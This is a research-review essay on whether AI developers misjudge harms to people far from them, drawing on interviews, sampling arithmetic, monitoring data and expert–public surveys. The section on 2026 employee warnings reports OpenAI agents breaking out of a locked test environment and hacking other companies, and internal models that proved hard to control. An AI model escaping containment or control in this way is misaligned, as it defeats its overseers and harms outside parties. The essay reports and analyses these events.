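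*Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who worked on medical AI at American universities. The participants worried about harm to patients, but had mostly learned about AI ethics informally. One had studied ethics at medical school but didn't connect that training with machine-learning research until reviewers of a manuscript brought up ethics. With only 13 volunteers, the study can't show how common such experiences are.

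### Telling programmers they are responsible

*‘It wasn’t me’* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested whether developers' sense of responsibility changes with how others describe their job. The online experiment randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to receive either a message that technology follows its own course and people can do little about it, or one that people direct technology and are responsible for it. The programmers then reported how far they intended to correct bias in AI, particularly against marginalised groups.

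Programmers who read that people were responsible expressed stronger intentions to correct bias. The difference came mainly from those who were more comfortable with inequality between groups, since the more egalitarian programmers intended to correct bias whichever message they read.

This is the only experiment here that tested programmers themselves, but it measured intentions, which people can state without acting on them. Participants who have just read about their responsibility can also guess which answer sounds good. It is unclear whether the message about responsibility strengthened intentions or the fatalistic one weakened them. If the fatalistic message weakened them, the common remark that AI is coming whatever anyone does may itself make developers less careful. The experiment did not vary distance or ask programmers how much harm they expected.

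### Surprises at work

Developers do think about far-off harm. Hagtvedt, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 64 people who created AI systems and five executives in 2018 and 2019 for *Bright and Dark Imagining*. Many pictured the future effects of their work in vivid detail, usually after something at work had surprised them, and the effects they pictured depended on the kind of surprise.

Most surprises came from the technology. One creator built a program to predict whether a drug would bind to its target and was surprised to find that it also sorted the drugs into groups. Results like this made AI seem like magic, and people who felt that way mainly imagined its benefits, a response Hagtvedt and colleagues call "bright imagining". These people thought of AI's possible harms as far in the future or as the fault of people who might misuse it. They developed their ideas freely and left safety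 to general measures, such as regulation, an off switch or a personal rule against military work.

Other surprises came from meeting users, testing a product in its setting or talking to people outside the field. A man developing a health-care robot saw fear in users' eyes at his first testing session and began to put ease of use ahead of accuracy and performance. Another discovered that his image classifier was miscounting pedestrians and bicycles, and thought of the people it might miss, such as a child on a scooter or someone in a wheelchair. Experiences like these prompted dark imagining, in which developers pictured specific harms. They worked out how their systems functioned, came to see them as controllable, and built limits into the design. One man who didn't want his game-design program to replace people made it wait for a human artist, so that it couldn't turn out 300 games in a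 day.

About half the participants mainly imagined benefits and about 30 per cent mainly imagined harms, though most did some of both. Technical surprises were routine, while surprises from users were rarer and depended on whether anyone went to meet users. A developer far from deployment will therefore see plenty of impressive results and few frightened users. Her view of the future could be too optimistic because she lacks information, even if she gives proper weight to everything she sees.

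When an AI system failed at a simple task, the creators interviewed tended to conclude that it was fallible and therefore harmless. This looks like a mistake about risk, because the danger of a program that writes police reports, for example, comes from its failures.

The interviews can't show that surprises caused these different outlooks. People who already worry about harm may be more likely to seek out users and to remember what upset them. Hagtvedt and colleagues also point out that their study doesn't show which approach reduces harm. Dark imagining might make a product safer, or it might lead to safeguards against things that would never have happened.

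### An excuse or a division of labour?

A developer who says "that's the deployer's job" may be excusing herself, but she may also be right. Cen and colleagues note that specialisation makes AI development more efficient, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) starts from the view that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities. A researcher at OpenAI can't check every police report in Colorado, and trying would be a poor use of her time.

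*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes allocating responsibility by how much each party contributes to a risk, knows about it, controls it and can prevent it, while the organisation that uses the system remains primarily responsible. By this standard, the police department is largely responsible for deciding whether to use Draft One for felony reports. Axon is more clearly responsible for finding out how often the program turns a "yeah" into a confession, because it can test the program on thousands of recordings. The department can't even compare first drafts with final reports, because Draft One doesn't keep the first drafts.

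The way a developer talks about responsibility doesn't show whether she is making excuses. An engineer who built demonstrations of machine translation told Widder and Nafus that "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Widder and Nafus heard this as a statement of fact rather than an attempt to escape blame. But moral disengagement is supposed to remove guilt, so someone who had successfully disengaged would sound just as matter-of-fact.

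Checking whether the other party does the job is more informative. The health-care developer with the cartoon dog described a safeguard that works if clinicians catch most of the program's mistakes, but not if they nearly always follow its recommendations. Hospital records of how often clinicians overrule wrong recommendations could settle this, but in many cases nobody has such records. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* attributes the difficulty of finding where a failure occurred or who could fix it to poor record-keeping along AI supply chains.

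A developer who relies on a safeguard that doesn't exist may honestly believe that it does. Her behaviour is better evidence of whether she is making excuses. If she sincerely leaves a task to the deployer, she has reason to pass on what the deployer needs, such as known error rates and the conditions in which the product fails. She should also change her mind if she learns that nobody downstream is checking. If she instead finds a new reason why the problem isn't hers, the original reason was probably an excuse. If she agrees that it is hers but does nothing, she may lack the authority to act.

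Another sign is whether she applies the same rule to those before and after her in the supply chain. The translation engineer did not take full responsibility for the software framework he used, because others had built it, and he left bias in the translations to whoever used his work next, because they would know about it. Either position is reasonable by itself, but if everyone in the chain took both, suppliers would leave bias to their customers, and customers would hold suppliers responsible for what they had built. *No One to Blame* adds that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and actively maintain them, so a sincere developer may be repeating an excuse that her employer finds useful.

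An experiment could test whether developers who assign responsibility to deployers are describing a sensible division of labour or making excuses. Developers would read about a product with a known fault and say whether the developer or the deployer should fix it. The description would randomly vary whether the deployer tests for the fault, and whether a fix would take a week of their own team's time or of another team's at the same company. If they are describing a sensible division of labour, their answers should depend on whether the deployer tests. If they are making excuses, they should assign the job to the deployer more often when the fix would take their own team's time. The experimenter could also ask how many people the fault will harm. If developers gave lower numbers when their own team would have to do the work, the excuse would have affected their judgement of risk as well as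 their sense of duty.

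## Do developers misjudge harm, or do they lack information and authority?

An engineer who reasons well and cares about the people her product affects can still greatly underestimate the harm it does, because she almost never sees any. She can also know about the harm but lack the authority to stop it. Both problems can occur without distance distorting her judgement, so anyone who claims such a distortion has to show that these simpler explanations aren't enough.

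### What 500 conversations can reveal

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 100,000 causes serious harm, or 100 a day. A developer reads 500 conversations picked at random. Each has a 0.99999 chance of not causing serious harm, so the chance that she sees no serious harm is 0.99999^500, or about 99.5 per cent.

The highest rate of harm compatible with her result, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 0.6 per cent, or 60,000 harmful conversations a day. The usual calculation solves (1 − p)^500 = 0.05 to find the rate p that would produce zero cases only one time in twenty. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one of the real cases, she would have to read about 300,000 conversations, which at a minute each would take well over two years of full-time work.

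Suppose 1,000 developers each read a different 500 conversations, and each uses the share that were harmful as her estimate of the true rate. About 995 see no harmful conversations and estimate zero. About five see one and estimate 1 in 500, which is 200 times too high. The average of all 1,000 estimates is 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate, but nearly everyone's estimate is too low. A survey that reported the typical answer would show that developers underestimate the harm, even though none of them discounted anything she saw. The other five would probably seem alarmist to their colleagues.

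Missing information can make estimates too high as well as too low. If a developer starts out thinking every possible rate of harm is equally likely and then reads 500 harmless conversations, they should estimate a rate of about 0.2 per cent, or 20,000 cases a day, which is far too high. Estimates are too low when people assume that what they haven't seen doesn't happen.

The same arithmetic applies to Draft One. If 2 reports in 10,000 contain a false confession, an engineer who checks 500 reports against the recordings has about a 90 per cent chance of finding none.

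### What monitoring adds

AI companies can get around this problem by having software read the conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2025. The software looked for signs that the chatbot might disempower users, for example by distorting their view of reality. Severe signs of each type appeared in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Someone who read 500 conversations would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing none of these.

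The subject of the conversations a developer reads also matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate potential for disempowerment, more than in any other area. An engineer who mostly reads conversations about programming could therefore underestimate how common this potential is, even from a large sample. However, *Who's in Charge?* found that users actually seemed to be disempowered in a smaller share of conversations than these figures for potential suggest.

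OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives similar figures on mental health. It estimates that 0.15 per cent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By February 2026, more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week were having such conversations. But only 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so a developer who read 500 random messages would probably see none.

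These people are at risk, and many may have been in distress before they opened ChatGPT. How much harm ChatGPT does depends on how it answers them. OpenAI estimates that a model update reduced unsatisfactory answers about self-harm and suicide by 65 per cent, but gives no absolute rate for everyday use. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, automated checks approved 91 per cent of the new model's answers, up from 77 per cent. OpenAI chose those conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9 per cent can't be applied to ordinary users. These figures aren't enough to work out how many people at risk received a bad answer.

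Monitoring rare events also produces many false alarms. Imagine that the chatbot with 100 harmful conversations a day has a detector that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Every day it will flag 99 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the company counts every flag as a case, it will overestimate the harm about a hundredfold. Checking every flag, at a minute each, would keep about 21 people busy all day, which a large company can afford. The checkers will also disagree sometimes. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

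A developer whose company monitors its product and shares the results with her can know far more about rare harms than one who relies on her own reading. She still won't learn what a user did after closing the window.

### People who never used the product

Conversation logs cover users, but many of the people an AI system harms never use it. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI. Most harmed people or organisations that weren't using the system. The most common cause was deliberate misuse, which contributed to 198 incidents. For example, criminals imitated company executives to commit fraud, and people made pornographic images of others without their knowledge. When an incident harmed users, the most common cause was false information from the system.

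In the data a company collects, a conversation that produces such an image may look like a success, since the user got what he asked for. The woman in the picture can't rate the answer or complain through the app. Her case may not enter the data at all. Li and colleagues found that the identified tools behind these images were built on open-source models, which people can run on their own computers without the developers receiving any record of what they do.

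Li and colleagues took their incidents from two databases that rely on public reports, so the incidents are not a random sample of harm, and they suspect that sensational cases such as deepfakes are overrepresented. Slow harms, such as losing the habit of thinking for oneself, rarely appear because both databases define an incident as a single event. Many of those slow harms may fall on users. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier analyzed 639 incidents involving all types of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own findings to differences between generative and older AI. Part of it may arise because Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, whereas Li and colleagues classified theirs by hand.

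Even data about affected people can mislead developers about how many there are. For *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who worked on AI systems against human trafficking. One of them, a researcher at an international organisation, warned that a change in the number of recorded victims reflects how many people received help, not how many were exploited. A developer who trained or tested a system on those records would know least about the victims nobody had found.

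### Late and scattered feedback

Information about harm often arrives late. Suppose the use of a product doubles every six months, harm grows in proportion to use, and each harm takes a year to come to light. Even if every victim complained, developers would now be receiving only a quarter as many complaints as the number of people the product is currently harming, because those complaints would be about harm done a year ago.

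For *“Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work”*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for areas such as health and conservation in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Nearly all had experienced what the paper calls a data cascade, in which an early problem with data causes trouble much later. Some had trained models on clean images, but in the field there was dust on the lens or the wind had moved the camera. The developers had not seen these conditions, and their tests didn't reveal the problem because they used the same clean data. They lacked this information because they were far from deployment, and a week in the field or a batch of dirty images could have supplied it.

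In other cases, somebody in the organisation knows about a danger but the person who decides does not. The best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. The evening before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way departments and ranks keep people from understanding what others know, even when nobody is hiding anything.

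But missing information only partly explains the Challenger disaster. Vaughan also shows that the people responsible for the boosters had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and had gradually come to accept the damage as normal. They were the people closest to the problem, so distance is a poor explanation for the shift in their judgement.

AI projects have similar gaps between organisations. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's participants said what charities know about trafficking passes through "a lot of layers in between" before it reaches the developers. Another, who helped build a tool for screening workers for signs of exploitation, found that meeting users could quickly change the project's direction.

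Public records of incidents could in principle close some of these gaps. The AI Incident Database was inspired by aviation, where detailed investigations let the whole industry learn from each crash. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, most of them from the news media. They accept the criticism that such reports usually contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake. Since 2023 the database's editors have invited the companies involved to add their own accounts, but only 5.8 per cent of new incidents have a response. Richards and colleagues mention one exception, the first time a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Official investigators published their findings, and a researcher identified 24 separate sources of risk from the public reports.

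Developers also can't learn from a list of incidents how often a harm occurs, because the list leaves out the uses that went well. An engineer who reads about ten false police reports can't tell whether they were among ten thousand reports or ten million. She may learn to consider a harm she had never thought of, but she also needs usage data to estimate its rate.

### Knowing without being able to act

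More information won't help much if the engineer has no say over the product. In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins (2026) report on interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. They conclude that all their participants had "ethical awareness without ethical agency": they recognised ethical problems but couldn't do much about them. One participant thought everyone's concerns were valid but added, "I think none of them get raised."

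Vlasceanu, Jay and Collins give five reasons for this. Engineers work at different levels of a system, some of them far from its users, which fragments responsibility. Companies hand ethics over to software tools and checklists. Managers reward speed more than rigour. Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation. Engineers also have to make ethical judgements without being trained to do so. According to the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), many participants could describe safeguards they would have liked to add. Vlasceanu, who led the research, says they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally".

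The interviews suggest that many engineers recognize harm, but they are much weaker evidence that engineers judge its size correctly. Participants could name problems such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions. Someone can name a problem and still be wrong about its frequency by a factor of a hundred, as the calculation with 500 conversations shows. Engineers may also prefer to say that their employer prevented them from acting, whether or not they tried to change anything, and this could itself be a form of moral disengagement.

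The interviews also cannot establish that the five conditions cause the inaction. If every participant was aware but powerless, there was nobody with real authority to compare them with. Vlasceanu and her colleagues plan a larger survey. They are confident that more ethics training won't solve the problem, which is in some tension with their finding that engineers lack training for the judgements they have to make. Their answer seems to be bringing people from other disciplines into the teams, which would supply the missing skills without retraining every engineer.

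Specialists whom companies employ to find ethical problems have had similar difficulties. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) examines people who tried to introduce ethical practices at technology companies. According to a summary by Stanford University's HAI institute, their teams had too few resources and no authority to act on the problems they identified. Product teams often consulted them shortly before launch. This limited their information as well as their authority, because a specialist with a few days can't collect the data needed for a good estimate.

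Researchers at the start of the supply chain may have even less control. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often cannot influence whether the military or a surveillance agency uses their work, so making them more aware of the possibility has limited value. That seems right for a method anyone can copy from a published paper, but less convincing for a company that can choose its customers. Even there, an individual researcher may have no say in that choice.

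Do-Ngoc and Carmel distinguish constrained action from displaced responsibility, two attitudes that can look the same from outside. In their example of constrained action, a participant building a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea thought they should spend time with the people the tool would affect. The fellowship funding the work provided neither the money nor the contacts to do this, and the participant lost motivation. In the example of displaced responsibility, another developer held that ethics is a matter for whoever applies a technology, not whoever builds it. More money and authority might have changed what the first developer did, but there is little reason to expect them to change the second's behaviour.

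The team behind the worker-screening tool did have some control. It considered collecting photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. Practitioners in the field supported the idea, but the developers decided that photographs carried "too much risk of harm" and left them out. The developers were further from the workers than the practitioners were, yet more cautious. This counts against the assumption that the people nearest to deployment always see the most danger, though one example can't show that distance makes developers careful.

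### How incentives keep developers uninformed

Developers can lack information because they lack the authority to decide what their company measures. Axon chose not to keep Draft One's first drafts because they could cause trouble for its customers. If an Axon engineer doesn't know how many false confessions the program produces, that incentive is the reason, and a better understanding of statistics wouldn't help her.

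Li and colleagues see a similar problem for people who don't use a product. They can't take their business elsewhere, and often their only remedy is slow and indirect, such as suing the developer. Companies therefore have little reason to study harm to these people, and Li and colleagues think outside bodies will probably have to require or reward such research. If they are right, usage monitoring will improve fastest for harms to paying customers, and developers' estimates of harm to everyone else will stay poor.

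### Choosing a remedy

The three explanations for a low estimate, or for doing nothing about a known harm, call for different remedies.

| Problem | What should help | What should do little |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't know how often harm occurs | Usage monitoring, complaints from non-users, detailed incident reports | The power to delay a launch |
| She knows but can't act, or loses by acting | The power to delay a launch, paid time for testing, protection for people who raise problems | More data about the same harm |
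| She has the facts but gives distant people's harm too little weight | Estimates from people outside the project, or training that changes how she weighs evidence | More data or more authority |

A company that picks the wrong row could waste a lot of effort. If engineers already know about a harm but can't get a fix approved, sending them to visit affected people will teach them more about the harm without giving them the authority to fix it. If a team can stop a launch but has no data on rare harms, it will have no grounds for using that power. Many companies probably need the remedies in both of the first two rows, and these are worth having even if distance does distort judgement.

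### Why interviews can't settle it

A developer who says "We didn't think it would happen very often" after a product has hurt someone may have had no data, or may have had data and discounted it. She may also have expected the harm, had no power to prevent it, and now prefer to sound mistaken rather than complicit. She may not know which of these is true, since people's memories of what they expected tend to change once they know the outcome. Do-Ngoc and Carmel acknowledge that accounts like these show how people interpret and justify their work, not how their systems perform.

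In their interviews, Do-Ngoc and Carmel asked a participant who used visa records, travel histories and addresses to find trafficking whether such data could lead to racial profiling. The participant replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Another participant, who built tools for police and border agencies, worried about biased training data and surveillance. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that an academic background and work in several professions had taught the second participant to notice such problems. If so, developers with similar information can notice different harms because of their education and work experience rather than their distance from the people affected.

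Dated records are more helpful than recollections for distinguishing misjudgment from a lack of information or authority. An investigator would want to know which error reports existed when a decision was made, who had read them, what harm rate the team wrote down, and who could have stopped the launch. An engineer who had accurate reports in her inbox but wrote down a low rate misjudged the evidence or ignored it. She lacked information if the reports never left another department, and she lacked authority if she wrote down the right rate and a manager overruled her.

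AI companies could also easily collect better evidence. Before OpenAI published its figure of 0.15 per cent, it could have asked several hundred employees, some of whom had worked with the monitoring data, to guess the figure anonymously, with a prize for the closest answer. If only those without access to the data guessed far too low, the problem would probably be a lack of information. If people who had seen an earlier month's figures also guessed far too low, a lack of data could not be the reason, and the prize would leave them little motive to understate the number.

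## Do AI developers rate risks lower than other people do?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but several surveys have compared AI experts with the public. The experts are much more optimistic about AI overall, but they are at least as worried about some kinds of harm. Few of these surveys single out the people who build the systems in use.

### Pew's experts and the American public

The largest comparison comes from Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024 (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Fifteen per cent of the experts and 51 per cent of the public were more concerned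 than excited about AI in daily life.

The gap depends on the type of harm. These are the shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned, from Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*:

| Concern | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |

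The public also worried more than experts did about data misuse and impersonation, although about 60 per cent of experts were highly concerned about data misuse and two-thirds were about impersonation.

Part of the gap on job losses comes from different forecasts. Sixty-four per cent of the public expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 39 per cent of experts. But for truck drivers, 62 per cent of experts expected fewer jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public. People who present papers at AI conferences probably have little in common with most truck drivers, so if social distance generally made experts overlook harm, they should have been more optimistic than the public here. They were more pessimistic, probably because they knew more about self-driving vehicles.

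Pew drew its experts from the authors and presenters at 21 conferences on business, policy, social science and ethics as well as technical research. The sample could therefore include an ethicist who has never trained a model and miss an Axon engineer who builds products but doesn't publish. The results describe only the experts who replied.

Newer surveys show that the public is still worried. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 16 per cent of the 5,119 US adults Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026 expected AI to be good for society, while 40 per cent expected it to be bad. The polling company SSRS describes another Pew survey from that June, in which 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. Both surveys covered the general public, so they can't show whether experts have changed their minds since 2024.

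### Ratings of 71 possible developments

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany, about things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments on likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether they would be good or bad overall. On a scale from −100 to 100, the experts' average risk rating was 19 and the public's was 35.

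Many of the statements behind this 15-point gap don't describe harms. For example, the public gave "creates many jobs" a risk rating of 29, while the experts gave it −21. Both groups gave 12 statements an overall value of −40 or lower, such as AI dividing society or supervising people's private lives. On those 12, the average risk rating was 49 among experts and 53 among the public, a gap of 4 points.

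The ratings of individual harms varied a lot:

| Development within ten years | Likelihood (experts / public) | Risk (experts / public) |
|---|---|---|
| AI favours certain groups of people | 67 / 13 | 62 / 38 |
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 |
| AI destroys many jobs | 57 / 46 | 46 / 49 |
| AI decides on medical treatments | 47 / 30 | 13 / 46 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 |
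| AI destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 |

Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so differences of less than about 25 points could be due to chance. Compared with the public, the experts clearly thought AI was more likely to favour certain groups and less likely to escape human control. They also saw much less risk in AI making medical decisions.

A low rating doesn't necessarily mean that experts underestimate harm to other people, because they were asked about risk to themselves. Brauner and colleagues also asked about risk to society, but left those answers out of their analysis because they were so similar to the answers about personal risk. Respondents also seem to have mixed likelihood with severity. Nothing could be more severe than the destruction of humanity, so the experts' rating of 31 must partly reflect their belief that it won't happen.

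Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts also give risk less weight when forming an overall opinion of AI. When the researchers compared individuals, benefits counted 3.2 times as much as risks for experts and about twice as much for the public. But when they compared the 71 statements, risk had almost the same weight in both groups. So there is little evidence that experts discount a danger once they have recognised it.

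### Experts who study the dangers

Experts in other samples seem much more worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, in three rounds so that they could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 12.8 per cent for false information.

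These experts can't be compared directly with Pew's, because the two groups answered different questions and because people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may worry more than most. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which allows up to a tenfold difference.

Estimates of the risk of human extinction also depend on who answers. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and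 60 per cent.

Knowledge of particular dangers may matter more than knowledge of AI in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading that research may make people worry, or worried people may be more inclined to read it.

### Gender, ethnicity and experience

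If social distance lowers concern, developers who belong to the groups that AI is most likely to harm should worry more than their colleagues. Some of the evidence fits this. In Pew's survey, 63 per cent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36 per cent of female experts. Women were also more worried about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information.

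Female experts were no more worried than male experts about impersonation, even though sexual deepfakes mostly target women. Among the general public, men and women differed little on most specific harms. Because the gender gap appears mainly among experts, belonging to an affected group can't easily explain it. Another possible explanation is that female experts more often work on ethics or social science.

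The shortage of women in the field also explains little of the gap between experts and the public. If half of Pew's experts had been women, and the men and women had each answered as they did, about 50 per cent of experts instead of 56 per cent would have expected a positive effect. Even the female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public, 22 per cent of whom expected a positive effect.

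*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to studying developers. The researchers surveyed 175 AI practitioners, mostly recruited on Twitter, and 743 people chosen to match the US population. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 140 practitioners and 516 members of the public remained. Participants rated the importance of values such as privacy and fairness in four systems for diagnosing disease, assessing loan applicants, targeting advertisements and recommending films.

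On average, practitioners rated privacy, safety, accountability, fairness and transparency as somewhat less important than the public did. But when they had to pick the five most important of 12 values, they chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety less often. They seem to have cared slightly less about most of these values but given fairness a higher priority among them.

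Women and black respondents rated most values as more important than other groups did. Fewer of the practitioners were women or black, which explained about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings. Experience of discrimination did not predict how important people thought fairness was, even though it should bring them closer to the victims of a biased system. Political views were a better predictor, with liberals more likely to put fairness ahead of performance.

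Familiarity with machine learning made no clear difference to any rating. People who knew about user research, the study of people who use a product, rated four of seven values as more important than others did. They may have learned this from users or chosen the field because they already cared about those values.

None of these ratings measures perceived risk. A practitioner might rate safety as less important because she cares less about accidents or because she thinks the system is already safe.

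### The certainty trough

There is also reason to expect developers to worry more than some people further from the technology. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie wrote that the engineers who produced the missiles' accuracy figures were less confident in the missiles' accuracy than managers and military users, who were committed to the missiles but hadn't produced the figures. The engineers knew about the assumptions and imperfect tests behind the figures. Outsiders, such as people who preferred bombers, had the greatest doubts.

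Uncertainty is fairly high among the people closest to the work, lower among those at a middle distance and higher again among those furthest away. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty the "certainty trough", a confusing name because people in the trough are the most certain.

If MacKenzie's idea applies to a tool like Draft One, a defence lawyer would have the most doubts about it, a researcher who had watched the model invent facts would have some, and a police chief who had bought it would have the fewest. The researcher's closeness to the system might raise her estimate of how often it makes mistakes, while her distance from the suspects described in its reports might lower her estimate of how much a mistake hurts them. These effects could offset each other, so a survey that asked only how worried she was might detect neither.

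A person can be less certain about a risk than someone else and still estimate it as lower. An engineer who thinks the error rate could be anywhere between 1 and 50 in 10,000 is less certain than a manager who is sure it is 20, but her best guess could still be 10.

The people who build a system are not always the best placed to see its flaws. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers in the 1990s, argued in 2005 that some were too attached to their models to see the flaws, and that other scientists who used the models were sometimes better placed to notice them. Developers may know the most about a system's weaknesses and still have the strongest wish to overlook them.

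Pew's results by employer are hard to interpret for the same reason. Sixty per cent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the company experts weren't just more trusting in general. They are nearer to commercial products, but they were also judging companies like their own. People who distrust such companies may not want to work for them, and many of the company experts may have worked for companies that buy AI rather than make it.

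### The employee warnings of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A copy of the list from the day of publication shows 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

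A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training its models.

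*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

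Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. This fits the certainty trough, which predicts that the people who make the models will have more doubts than those who manage the companies. There is also evidence against this. The signatories of the July statement include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic as saying "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". The two accounts are compatible if the most worried senior people are researchers who see every test result, rather than executives who mainly deal with customers and investors. But nobody has published a survey of these companies that separates the two groups.

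The warnings are also a poor measure of what employees in general believe. Mills's sources were a few people willing to talk to a reporter. The statement's signatories included recruiters and sales staff as well as researchers, and the list doesn't show how many colleagues declined to sign. The Decoder, which reports on AI, points out that the statement doesn't call for a pause and that the signatories disagree with one another. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 50 per cent.

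Even so, the warnings show that a developer can work far from the people her product affects and still be very worried about it. The academic experts in Brauner and colleagues' survey thought AI was unlikely to escape human control, while the public thought it fairly likely. On this question, the alarmed employees are closer to the public than to the academics. They may be more worried than the academics because they have seen unreleased models, or because AI advanced a lot between the survey and the warnings.

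However, these employees would be victims of the catastrophe they fear, so they are not socially distant from the people it would harm. They have also seen the dangerous behaviour in their own tests. A false confession in Colorado, by contrast, happens to somebody else, and they don't see it in the laboratory. An OpenAI researcher could be terrified of losing control of a future model and still greatly underestimate how often Draft One attributes statements to suspects that they never made.

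### Future catastrophe and present harm

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does. If they are right, the alarm of 2026 could draw developers' attention away from problems such as biased decisions or false police reports.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether reading about AI's catastrophic risks makes the public less concerned about its immediate harms. In three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about immediate harms, which already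 worried them more.

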